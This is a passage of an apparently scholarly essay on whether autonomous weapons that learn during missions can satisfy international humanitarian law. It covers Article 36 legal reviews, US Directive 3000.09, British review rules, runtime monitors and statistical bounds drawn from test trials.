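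The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), a letter to parliament, accepted advice to work for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its stated aim was to preserve human judgement in the use of weapons, which is only indirectly relevant to whether weapons should learn. The ministers also wanted a definition that would exclude existing air defences such as the Goalkeeper gun and the Patriot missile system. Germany made a joint proposal with France at the UN talks in 2017, but this shared diplomacy is little evidence of what German commanders want.

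The United States has been the most careful to keep its options open. According to Just Security, a natural reading of Directive 3000.09 is that the Pentagon does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has never said directly that it isn't deploying them. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible, so Jeangène Vilmer read too much into the phrase in taking it as another way of ruling out full autonomy. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said, according to NDTV, that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The targeting doctrine approved two months earlier described future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

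These policies show that several governments are wary of weapons outside human control. They are much weaker evidence that armed forces have no use for in-mission learning, because most of the policies do not address it. A government may also refuse a weapon for ethical or diplomatic reasons even though its officers want it. The Dutch ministers sought a ban, which suggests they believed that someone wanted these weapons.

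### Soldiers also learn in the field

Soldiers already learn during missions. A patrol that has been ambushed twice from behind the same kind of wall will approach the next one differently, and no lawyer reviews the change. It may seem inconsistent to accept this from soldiers but not from a drone.

A commander can ask a sergeant what the patrol has concluded and correct the sergeant if it is wrong, but nobody can do this with the changed parameters of a weapon that has retrained itself. Soldiers' mistakes are also mostly familiar. Officers know that a tired soldier may mistake a shovel for a rifle, and they guard against it, but they can't anticipate as well what a retrained model will confuse. French soldiers must also refuse unlawful orders and can be prosecuted for war crimes, while a weapon, as the French Defense Ethics Committee points out, is a thing and can bear no responsibility.

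Military units can also learn terrible lessons, for example that any man on a motorcycle is an enemy, and pass them on to new arrivals. The UK Ministry of Defence allows a developer to argue that an AI system poses no greater risk than the human decision-making it replaces. This is a fair test, and a learning weapon might one day pass it, but the weapon would have to keep passing it as it changed. The ministry also encourages people and AI systems to train together and learn from each other, but requires assurance of how each team behaves.

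Armies limit what soldiers may change on their own from experience. A gunner may work out how to aim better in a crosswind, but may not add fuel lorries to the target list. That decision belongs to the people who set the rules of engagement. The comparison with soldiers supports, at most, letting weapons learn how to hit targets better without letting them change what counts as a target.

### How much foresight fixed limits preserve

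Limits on a self-learning weapon's behaviour may give commanders enough foresight over an empty stretch of sea, but not over a town. British rules require measures to constrain an AI system's behaviour by place, time or function, so that people can estimate the risks better. A drone limited to four attacks, within six hours and 20 square kilometres, can make at most four wrong attacks, but its commander still does not know which objects it will hit.

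A limit on function can preserve more. Let θ₀ be the parameters that people approved and θₜ the parameters after some learning. The developer could allow an attack only if

f(x; θ₀) > τ and f(x; θₜ) > τ

so that the approved model and the changed model must both recognise a target. Learning can then make the drone hold its fire, but can never make it attack an object that the approved version would have spared. The test results for wrongful attacks remain valid as an upper limit for each object it meets, provided the conditions still resemble those of the test. They do not limit the total for the mission if learning also changes where the drone flies, because it may then meet more civilians.

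With this protection, the drone can no longer learn to recognise a new disguise, which was the main attraction of learning. It can still learn to ignore real radars, perhaps because the enemy has used decoys to train it to do so, which may endanger a helicopter crew. Bounded learning therefore addresses the objection about foresight fairly well, but mostly by giving up the ability to learn new targets.

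### Opponents with fewer scruples

Governments' most common objection to declining the capability is competition from rivals. The British government said in its reply to a House of Lords committee that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible" in their use of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. American targeting doctrine cites rivals' progress in AI as one reason US forces may need completely autonomous systems in future. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability*, an article in an Australian Army journal, starts from the principle that "operational advantage favours the side that adapts more quickly".

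That principle is about armies and does not imply that each weapon has to adapt by itself. The Australian article proposes a support element to make adaptation a core capability of the army, which is close to what Ukrainian engineers do when they update drones between flights. An opponent whose drones learn in flight will sometimes be ahead by a few hours, but its drones may learn from decoys, attack its own lorries and fail to do their part in the plan. If the opponent breaks the law, v drops out of the comparison, but d stays the same.

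This reply is weaker against an opponent that cares little about its own losses. The French committee thought that terrorist groups or certain states might acquire fully autonomous weapons regardless of the effects on civilians, or even on their own troops. For such groups and states, d may also be small, and even a slight benefit could be worth having. A force that observes the law could then be at a disadvantage in some fights.

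The French and Dutch answer is to study such weapons without using them. The committee wanted France to continue research so that it could defend itself against fully autonomous weapons. The Dutch government insisted that its defence ministry be able to investigate the systems that opponents might field, even if international law would forbid the Dutch to use them. This is sensible, but a force that has built a learning weapon to study it is close to having one it can use. The British minister in the House of Lords used the competition argument to oppose a binding treaty, which he called "a gift to our adversaries", but in the same speech he denied any intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Competition can make a government reluctant to give up the option of having such weapons even if it does not want them.

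### Commanders under pressure

A commander facing heavy, imminent losses may accept a risk that seemed absurd in peacetime. Recent US decisions have added to the pressure to act quickly. On 28 September 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using anti-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials are to give interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and to complete legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. They may repeat a safety review only if a material change creates new risk. That rule suits a system that people modify occasionally, but it would be hard to apply to one that modifies itself every hour.

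Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Neither decision mentions weapons that learn during missions, and the anti-drone memo does not change the rules on operational use. Still, an organisation that rewards speed will be tempted to cut back on the slow work of proving that a changing weapon remains safe and lawful.

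Some commanders probably would entrust critical functions to a self-learning weapon if the alternative were defeat, which is a good objection to Vestner and Rossi's prediction. It does not refute the argument for declining the capability, which concerns what a force has reason to do. If anything, it suggests that the force should decide when it buys the weapon, and should have the developer leave out the ability to learn during missions, because a commander in trouble will find it hard to resist switching it on. British rules already point this way by making a senior officer responsible for identifying and managing any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness.

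### A refusal limited to targeting

The case for declining self-learning weapons depends heavily on which function learns. The JDAM's self-adjusting flight controller barely reduces the commander's ability to foresee what the weapon will do, since it plays no part in choosing targets. A jammer that learns to defeat an unknown radar may save its aircraft. It might disturb friendly radios or a civilian airport, but fixed limits on power and frequency can contain much of that interference. Refusing all self-learning functions would give up both capabilities for little gain in safety.

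The argument against letting a weapon learn during a mission which objects to attack is strong enough for a force that observes IHL to refuse such learning as a rule. The alternatives already provide most of the benefit, feedback about mistakes is poor, and both the danger to friendly troops and the burden of proof are at their highest. The refusal should cover any change that can add to what the weapon attacks, including changes to thresholds and mission limits, and should extend to a learning jammer if it passes targets to a missile. The example of the late drone shows that timing needs fixed limits too, though a commander can set those without forbidding all learning. The UK Ministry of Defence prefers to judge case by case. It lists adaptive behaviour among the things that can make AI hard to assure, and forbids the use of AI where the resulting risk is too great. For target selection,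 this approach would nearly always lead to refusal as well.

The submarine on its three-month patrol is the hardest case for this view, because no substitute for self-learning helps in time and nobody can check what the submarine learns. A navy that refuses to let it learn new targets may lose weeks of useful patrol and would have to plan for that, for instance by sending a second vessel with updated software.

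## When a change the weapon makes to itself requires a new legal review

If a navy let its submarine learn the sound of a new propeller during a mission, the submarine would return with a different way of choosing targets from the one the navy's lawyers had examined. An engineer who loaded the same change in port would normally have to tell those lawyers. Whether the navy must also tell them when the submarine changes itself depends on the purpose of a legal review and on what counts as "new" under Article 36.

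### What reviewers ask

American reviewers first ask three questions from the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, listed in McKee and Colclough's Lieber Institute article: whether the weapon by design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider how the armed forces plan to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers that offers advice to arms manufacturers, gives states bound by Article 36 a longer list that includes severe, long-term damage to the environment and foreseeable changes in the law.

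Learning hardly affects most of these answers, since a drone's warhead causes the same wounds whatever the drone has learned. For a rifle, reviewers can largely stop there, because the soldier decides where to aim and the rules on attacks govern that decision. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's task, so many weapons lawyers argue that the review must also establish whether people can use the weapon as intended and still comply with the rules on attacks. If the weapon's behaviour later changes through learning, that finding may no longer hold.

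There is no agreed standard for how reliable the weapon must be. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia expected attackers to have a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while the rules of engagement of at least two countries require "reasonable certainty". Some writers want machines to at least match a trained operator, and to do better where possible. If a state approved a drone on condition that it wrongly attacks no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, it can check whether a later version still meets that condition, which it could not do if it had merely found the drone "sufficiently reliable".

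Buchan argues that a review should also help commanders understand how to use complex technologies lawfully. On this view, a learned change can make the review's advice wrong even if the weapon is still lawful. Suppose reviewers warn that a drone confuses buses with army lorries at dusk, so the commander avoids using it then. If the drone has since learned to make the same mistake at noon, a commander relying on the warning will wrongly expect it to distinguish buses from lorries at that time.

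### How "new" came to include "modified"

Article 36 applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon" and does not mention modification. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, it also covers an existing weapon whose function has changed and a weapon modified after passing a review. States that are known to conduct reviews mostly agree, at least where the change could matter legally. If modifications were exempt, a state could get a harmless version approved and then alter it without another review.

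This reading applies fairly easily to software. Pump Court Chambers considers that a system can become legally new when an update changes how it selects or engages targets, or when it is used unchanged in a different environment or against a different class of target. It acknowledges that nobody has settled how much change is enough.

The argument for reviewing changes that a weapon makes to itself is that they can have the same effects as changes made by an engineer. Suppose two drones end up with identical parameters, one because an engineer retrained it and the other because it retrained itself. They will attack the same vehicles and endanger the same people. If the drone retrained by the engineer needs a new review because it behaves differently from the approved version, so does the drone that retrained itself.

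Approval of a drone that learns covers the changes it later makes to itself only if the reviewers examined what its learning might lead to. That is a much harder task than reviewing a guided missile, which revises its estimate of the target's position many times a second. Nobody treats the missile as a new weapon after each revision, because reviewers know that every estimate serves the same choice of target.

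A more textual objection is that study, development, acquisition and adoption are all things a state does, and a drone updating itself during a mission is none of them. The best reply is that a state that keeps using the changed drone has adopted it in its new form. This is convincing for the next mission, when officials have had a chance to inspect the drone, but strained for an attack an hour after the update, before any official knows of it. The duty to review a learned change is therefore clearest once the weapon has returned from its mission.

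A legal review starts when somebody who has changed a weapon, or wants to, tells a lawyer. When a weapon learns during a mission, nobody decides to make the change, so nobody submits it for review. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested in 2017 that a system could report on its own learning so that users would know when a new review might be necessary. That would help, but the developer would have to decide what the system should report. A lawyer would learn nothing from a report that 5,120 weights had changed. It would be very useful to report that the drone now treats lorries with raised masts as radars, but that is hard to work out from the weights.

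### British and American thresholds

Britain's written policy sets the lowest threshold for a new review. Any change in a system's use or capability leads to one, according to *UK Weapon Reviews*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2016 account of its procedure. The ministry also reviews equipment that others might not regard as a weapon, such as data links and software that processes target data. Military lawyers normally review equipment when the ministry commits money to development, when it commits to buying the equipment, and when the finished equipment enters service. The procurement team checks that the lead lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer must also sign. If fighting makes a change urgent, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later.

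Taken literally, the British rule covers almost everything useful that a drone could learn, since learning is pointless unless it changes what the drone can do. When the lawyers conclude that something needs no review, they record a "non-review", which they could do quickly for a trivial change. But a person still has to look at the change first, and the procedure assumes that a procurement team can explain the change.

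In the United States, Directive 2311.01, on the law of war, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to McKee and Colclough. The 2020 version was apparently still current in June 2026, when the Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026) cited it.

Army Regulation 27-53 sets a higher threshold for changes made after a weapon is fielded. According to McKee and Colclough, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid. The National Security Law Division, an office under the Army's most senior lawyer, must then conduct a new review.

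The argument that the rule covers only changes made by soldiers, and not those a drone makes to its own software, is weak because the legal opinion becomes outdated whoever makes the change. The word "substantially" is a greater obstacle to applying the rule. Soldiers who weld a new warhead onto a drone know they have changed it and can ask whether the change is substantial, but when a drone makes a thousand small updates in flight, there may be no point at which anyone has reason to ask.

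### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 adds a policy review in which three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, annotates the current version in *NOTEWORTHY* and considers a new rule on modified weapons particularly consequential. Under this rule, an approved weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

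Several types of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. That exemption would cover many jammers. An exempt jammer could relearn all its jamming techniques without senior review, though the ordinary rules on acquisition and legal review would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need".

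It is hard to know how officials interpret "substantially". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. In 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons.

The threshold for testing is lower than for legal review. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must identify new "operating states" and test each new or revised one. The directive does not define the term, which seems to mean something like a mode, such as searching, tracking or attacking. If the rules for moving between states change, the whole system may need testing again.

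In 2020 the Congressional Research Service, describing the 2012 version, gave machine learning as an example of how a weapon's operating state might change and so require new tests. This is the clearest indication in the American material that a change made by learning is treated like any other. But a drone can retrain its recognition model and attack different things while keeping the same modes. The broader rule on "any further changes" would then have to apply.

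These tests are meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* quotes the 2012 definition, which covers damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because the definition depends on what people intended, a drone that has learned to attack fuel lorries causes an unintended engagement whenever it hits one that its operators did not intend to target, even if its software worked perfectly.

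As Scharre points out, the 2023 version of the directive defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, so it does not require that they never happen. It also requires testing to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator for further input.

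The service that owns the weapon must monitor it after fielding for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were each building a military AI system. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey suggests that a weapon could change for some time before anyone noticed, but it does not show that the Pentagon breaks its own directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

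None of these rules bans weapons from learning during missions. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said when the 2023 version appeared that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. But that version does require evidence that people can reprogramme a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which favours retraining between missions.

A separate Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, goes further. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction covers code that developers produce using AI, and probably does not extend to new weights in a drone that is already flying. Still, it would be odd to require human approval when AI rewrites a safety function during development but not when it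 does so during a mission.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09, and that period ended on 3 September. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A weapon that learns while out of radio contact would have trouble meeting that definition, at least until it returned.

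Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. It is aimed at suppliers and hackers, and no matching clause covers a system that modifies itself. The omission may be accidental, since a commander would want to know about either kind of change equally.

The deadline passed without a new directive. None had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report cited in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, and there seems to have been no public release since. Congress may also act. A Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In mid-November House and Senate staff were still negotiating the annual defence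 bill, which usually includes such rules. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, work starts again under new committee leaders, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

For weapons that learn, the most important question is whether the revision keeps "system algorithms" on the list of changes that can require new approval, because no other item on the list can cover every kind of learning. The directive's scope also matters, and CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The directive would then cover a targeting program that retrained itself at headquarters, much as the British review process already does.

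### Three learned changes

The condition that separates optimisation from modification can also serve as a threshold for review. Under that threshold, a weapon needs a new review if learning changes the type of risk it poses to civilians or increases that risk, regardless of how much of its software has changed.

The table applies this test and the national rules to three changes, assuming the rules treat a change the weapon makes to itself like one made by people. The answers are based on the wording of the rules because no government has published a decision on a similar case.

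| Learned change | UK process | Army Regulation 27-53 | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Test of legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aim at a moving target | Yes, or a recorded non-review | Probably not | Probably not, but new tests | Usually not |
| Recognising a disguised tank | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the disguise takes it outside the earlier approval | Only if it endangers more civilians |
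| Firing closer to civilians | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a change to the algorithms | Yes |

A change that only improves the weapon's aim does not alter its purpose or expected effects, so only the British wording clearly requires a new legal review, unless the weapon's misses now land somewhere more dangerous.

The case of the disguised tank is harder. McKee and Colclough leave it open, and suggest that the Army decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires another review. Directive 3000.09 gives a firmer answer because its list includes enemy countermeasures. Tanks covered in tyres may well fall outside an approval to use a drone against bare tanks, but they would fall within an approval that covers tanks in any condition.

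Under the test of legal risk, whether the drone needs a new review depends on how often it makes mistakes. Suppose the approved drone wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian lorries it passes. After it learns to recognise tanks covered with tyres, it attacks five in 1,000, because some lorries carry scrap tyres. On a mission that takes it past 400 civilian lorries, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.4 to 2. The type of risk is the same but the degree is five times as high, so the drone needs a new review. It would not need one if the error rate had stayed at one in 1,000.

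In the last case, suppose the approved drone holds its fire when it detects a civilian within 100 metres of the target, and it learns to reduce that distance to 60 metres. Its mission, surroundings and targets are unchanged. Of the items in Directive 3000.09, only "system algorithms" could cover this, and officials would have to agree that altering one number makes a substantial difference. They should agree, because the number determines how close a civilian can be to the target when the drone fires. The weapons lawyer William Boothby goes further and considers it legally unacceptable for a system to loosen limits that reflect the law on targeting, though he would accept one that learned to detect civilians more reliably. His view seems right, and the developer should make it impossible for the drone to loosen this limit, because a review after the strike would be too late to protect a civilian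 70 metres from the target.

The test of legal risk suits a learning weapon better than the other thresholds because it measures what the change could do to people. It is also the hardest to apply, because finding out whether a review is necessary takes most of the work of a review. In the tank example, the lawyer needs both error rates, and only new trials with civilian lorries can supply the second.

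Small changes can also add up. If each hourly update raises the risk by 1%, no single update looks important, but after three days the risk has roughly doubled. Reviewers would have to compare every version with the one they approved, not just the previous one. They should also consider more than the risk to civilians. A weapon that learned to keep firing at wounded soldiers might endanger no additional civilians, but the law protects those soldiers too.

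### Could faster reviews keep up?

McKee and Colclough worry more that reviews are too slow. They call the Army's centralised process a "single point of failure" and propose three remedies.

The Army could let a unit's legal adviser carry out a preliminary review, with final approval to follow from a higher level. It could delegate some categories of review to commanders and lawyers at theatre headquarters, which run operations across a region. In one variant, the central office would review a base system and theatre headquarters would check later modifications. The Army could also create a fast-track board that sets priorities and uses AI to sort incoming cases.

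All three would probably speed up the approval of updates that engineers write. A brigade lawyer who has watched the trials can advise the same afternoon, and Britain already accepts oral advice in urgent cases. Pump Court Chambers recommends that developers keep logs showing exactly what changed between versions and provide tests as evidence with each update. A local lawyer under pressure from the commander might approve too much, which is presumably why McKee and Colclough keep the final decision at a higher level, at least in peacetime.

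Changes made during a mission are harder to review. If 100 drones each updated themselves once an hour, they would produce 2,400 changes a day, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take 50 lawyers working 24 hours a day. The lawyers would also need a working radio link and some evidence of how each new version behaves, and both are likely to be missing. AI could screen out most of the changes, but no person would have approved a change that software cleared by itself. Reviewing the base system would help only if lawyers could also approve the permitted changes before the weapon learned them.

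The Pentagon's recent effort to speed up approvals for anti-drone weapons has the same limits. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new version of Hegseth's September memo, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Lawyers still have about ten days for a review, in which time a weapon that updated itself hourly would change 240 times. The ten days begin only when the lawyers receive the information they need, and nobody would be sending it after each update. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo also requires officials to use clearances another service has already given. That works for weapons with the same configuration, but weapons that learn separately do not stay the same for long.

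Faster reviews help much more with retraining between missions. In the earlier example of an enemy who introduces a new trick every six weeks, engineers who responded in six hours left the drones out of date for 0.6% of the time. Adding a ten-day legal review would raise that figure to about 24%, while a six-hour review would raise it to 1.2%. Slow reviews could therefore create a demand for in-mission learning that would not otherwise exist.

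If an armed force lets a weapon learn in flight, lawyers can realistically review the changes only after it lands. The force can then ground the weapon until lawyers approve the new version or engineers restore the old one. This protects people on the next mission, but a single-use munition doesn't return, and a drone that does may already have made several attacks with versions no lawyer had reviewed.

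## Whether a review can cover behaviour the weapon has not yet learned

Approval has to come before the weapon changes, or a version that no lawyer has reviewed could carry out an attack. Reviewers could try to examine everything the weapon might learn, or repeat the review often enough to keep up with the changes. The designer could also set limits that learning cannot alter and add separate software to enforce them.

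### Approving every outcome before launch

According to the ICRC, the purpose of Article 36 is to determine whether weapons are lawful before they enter a state's arsenal. For a weapon that learns, reviewers would have to predict what it might encounter, how each experience would change its software, and whether it would still be lawful after each change.

The number of situations to test quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose each situation a drone meets has ten features, such as the type of vehicle, the light and the number of people nearby, and each feature has five possible values. That makes 5^10, or about 9.8 million, situations, and testing them all at one a minute would take almost 19 years. Those tests would be enough only for a frozen model, because a learning drone's response also depends on what it met earlier, and three encounters in a row can occur in nearly 10^21 different ways.

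Testers try only a sample of situations and assume that the drone will behave similarly in similar ones. If the drone learns, they would also have to sample the histories it might learn from. The most dangerous of these may be ones that an enemy stages, which a random sample is unlikely to contain.

Advance approval becomes practical when the designer restricts learning enough for reviewers to identify the worst result. Suppose the drone may only raise its threshold for attack, from 0.80 to at most 0.95. Raising the threshold can only remove targets, so testers need to examine only the 0.80 setting. Nobody can find the worst case this way if the drone may change all ten million parameters of its recognition model.

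According to Buchan, technical experts must satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to constant and direct human control. If those restrictions are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may have to reject the weapon. Most of these restrictions suit a self-learning weapon poorly, because it has little to learn in stable surroundings, and an operator in constant control could be asked to approve each change.

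### Repeating the review after fielding

Advance approval is so difficult that many weapons lawyers favour further reviews while a weapon is in service. Vestner and Rossi call their version "runtime verifications". It starts with a certificate for a limited set of scenarios. Developers then monitor the weapon in operation and report to regulators, who can reassess it and order corrections. Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews also extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life.

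Buchan cites the Australian guide but disagrees with it about what Article 36 requires. In his view, a new review is needed only after a material change. This is a reasonable way to save lawyers' time when people modify a weapon, but it helps less when a weapon modifies itself, because somebody has to examine the weapon to find out whether the change was material. Buchan also doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review AI. Without that knowledge, frequent reviews near the front would be even harder.

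A more basic objection is that periodic reviews can come too late. W. Hays Parks, an American weapons lawyer, wrote in 2005 that the words "new" and "acquisition or adoption" make the duty in Article 36 prospective, so the review should come before use. If lawyers examined a learning drone once a month, they could find that it had spent three weeks attacking in a way that nobody had approved. Parks added that a prohibited weapon gets no "free pass" just because a state acquired it before joining the relevant treaty, so his reading allows later reviews, but only in addition to the one before use.

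Legal writers who defend periodic review say that each review, including the first, must cover the weapon's present behaviour and any behaviour it might reasonably adopt before the next review. If reviewers can do this, the weapon never attacks in a way they have not considered, and the series of reviews satisfies Article 36.

The condition is sound, but it turns periodic review into a series of advance approvals, each covering a shorter time. It therefore works only if something limits how much the weapon can learn between reviews. One way is to cap the total change. Suppose reviewers accept learning that alters a drone's action in at most 0.05% of encounters, and each hourly update can alter it in at most 0.005%. After ten updates the total could reach the cap, so the drone must stop learning until somebody reviews it. Without a review during a three-day mission, it would fly the last 62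 hours with a frozen model.

Reviewers should interpret "reasonably" to include anything an enemy could plausibly teach the weapon, which makes the set of behaviours to consider much larger. A drone might be unlikely to learn to ignore radars or attack lorries in ordinary use, but quite likely to do so if an enemy feeds it decoys.

There is little sign that states repeat reviews even for ordinary weapons. In 2016 the British campaign group Article 36 noted that the ICRC had recommended revisiting a review when new evidence emerged after deployment, but the group found no evidence that states did so. Reviews are mostly secret, so some states may have repeated them without disclosing it, but a monthly review of every learning weapon would go far beyond known practice.

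### How a runtime monitor works

In 2018 the Office of the US Secretary of Defense suggested another approach for the most demanding adaptive systems. Developers would build in an architecture, from an early stage, that confines the system to allowable, predictable and recoverable behaviour while it runs. A runtime monitor can do this. Unlike Vestner and Rossi's verifications, which detect and report problems, it can block an action before it happens.

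The learning software proposes an action, such as releasing a munition at a certain place. The monitor, whose code the learning software cannot change, compares the proposal with fixed limits. If the action is within them, the monitor lets it proceed. Otherwise it blocks the action and switches to a simple fallback that people have already approved, such as flying home. Reviewers then have to understand the monitor, the limits and the fallback, but not the internal workings of the learned model.

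This works well for limits that instruments can measure. For the earlier limits of four attacks, six hours and 20 square kilometres, the monitor can count releases, read a clock and check the drone's position, though it has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. If the drone has a turning radius of 200 metres and is flying straight at the boundary, the monitor must start the turn at least 200 metres away, or 300 metres if jamming could shift the measured position by 100 metres. Nothing the drone has learned affects this calculation, as long as the monitor controls the steering and the release of weapons.

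A rule against attacking civilians is different because no instrument measures whether somebody is a civilian. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard sheep is a civilian, but if he fires at soldiers he loses protection from attack while he is taking part in the fighting. A soldier who surrenders gains that protection even though he is still in uniform. The monitor would therefore have to interpret what people are doing, which is the task that led engineers to use machine learning.

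The designer can replace the legal rule with a measurable one, such as no attack within 500 metres of a mapped hospital, or no attack when a heat sensor detects a person within 100 metres of the target. Such rules are useful, but a map does not show a clinic that opened after it was made, and a heat sensor cannot detect people through a roof. The second rule would also block most attacks on enemy soldiers.

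Alternatively, the monitor could have its own frozen recognition model. In the earlier example, the drone learned to recognise tanks covered with tyres and then began to attack five in every 1,000 civilian lorries. If the monitor blocked 95% of those attacks, the rate would fall to one in 4,000. However, the 95% would have to hold for those lorries, which were carrying scrap tyres. If the tyres also cause the monitor's model to misidentify the lorries, it will block far fewer attacks.

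### Learning that can only add caution

Boothby would accept learning that helps a weapon detect civilians more reliably, but not learning that loosens limits based on targeting law. This distinction suggests a different kind of limit, on what the weapon may learn. For cases in between, he wanted testing to establish how the designer had limited the learning process and whether the results of all possible learning would comply with the law. The second requirement brings back the problem of approving everything in advance, unless a designer can permit only the acceptable kind of learning.

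A designer can come close by using the earlier double check on targets for civilians too. The drone keeps the approved civilian detector and trains a second one alongside it. Let c be a detector's score for how strongly a picture suggests that civilians are present, and κ the score at which the drone must hold its fire. The drone may attack only if

c(x; θ₀) < κ and c(x; θₜ) < κ

θ₀ stands for the approved parameters and θₜ for the learned ones. The second detector can add reasons to hold fire but cannot cancel a warning from the first. The drone must also be unable to change κ or the distance at which it looks for civilians.

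Replacing the old detector with a better one would not be enough. Suppose the approved detector finds 90 of 100 civilians and the learned one finds 97, but the learned one misses two people whom the approved one would have found. The drone has become more reliable by Boothby's standard, but it has also loosened a constraint, because a rule against firing near detected civilians no longer protects those two people. If the drone keeps both detectors, it finds 99 of the 100.

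The drawback of the double check is that the drone can never unlearn a false alarm. If the approved detector mistakes fence posts for people, the drone will hold its fire near fences for the whole patrol, even after the second detector has learned the difference. Boothby would presumably welcome that improvement, since a detector with fewer false alarms is more reliable, but the double check stops the drone from acting on it. An enemy could also set out mannequins in civilian clothes until the second detector learned to report civilians everywhere.

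These drawbacks are tolerable for a drone that hunts radars, but they may not be for a gun that defends a town against incoming missiles, because people in the town may die when it does not fire. A designer can therefore limit the weapon to learning that adds restraint. This limit usually protects civilians, but it permits less learning than Boothby would allow.

### What 3,000 clean trials can support

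Reviewers also need to know how far tests done before launch still apply after the drone has learned something. In the earlier example, the approved drone met 3,000 civilian vehicles and attacked none, so testers could be 95% confident that its true rate of violations per encounter, p, was at most about 0.1%. The figure comes from the chance of such a clean result:

(1 − p)^3000

This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%.

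Now let the drone learn, under a guarantee that it will choose a different action from the approved version in at most 0.05% of encounters. The learned version can commit a violation only where the approved version would have committed one too, or where the two versions act differently. Adding the two possibilities gives

p(learned) ≤ 0.1% + 0.05% = 0.15%

| Limit on how often the drone may act differently | Upper bound on violations per encounter |
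|---|---|
| Never (frozen model) | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of encounters | 0.15% |
| 1% of encounters | 1.10% |
| 0.05% after each of 72 updates, measured against the previous version | 3.70% |
| No limit | None |

Without a limit, the drone could learn to attack every civilian vehicle it meets, and this would not contradict any of the trials. In the fourth row, 72 small steps add up to a difference in 3.6% of encounters, which is another reason to measure change against the approved version.

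The 0.15% bound assumes that the trials were independent, so 3,000 pictures of the same 30 lorries would not qualify, and that the testers recognised every violation. It also assumes that learning does not change where the drone flies, because a new route could expose it to a different mix of vehicles. Most importantly, it assumes that conditions on the mission match those in the trials. This is awkward because changed conditions are the main reason for wanting the drone to learn.

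An average can also hide a serious change in how the drone treats a small group. If one civilian vehicle in 2,000 is an ambulance, the drone could learn to attack every ambulance and still act differently in only 0.05% of encounters with civilian vehicles. Reviewers would need a separate limit and separate trials for ambulances, and for any other group they want to be sure the drone has not learned to attack.

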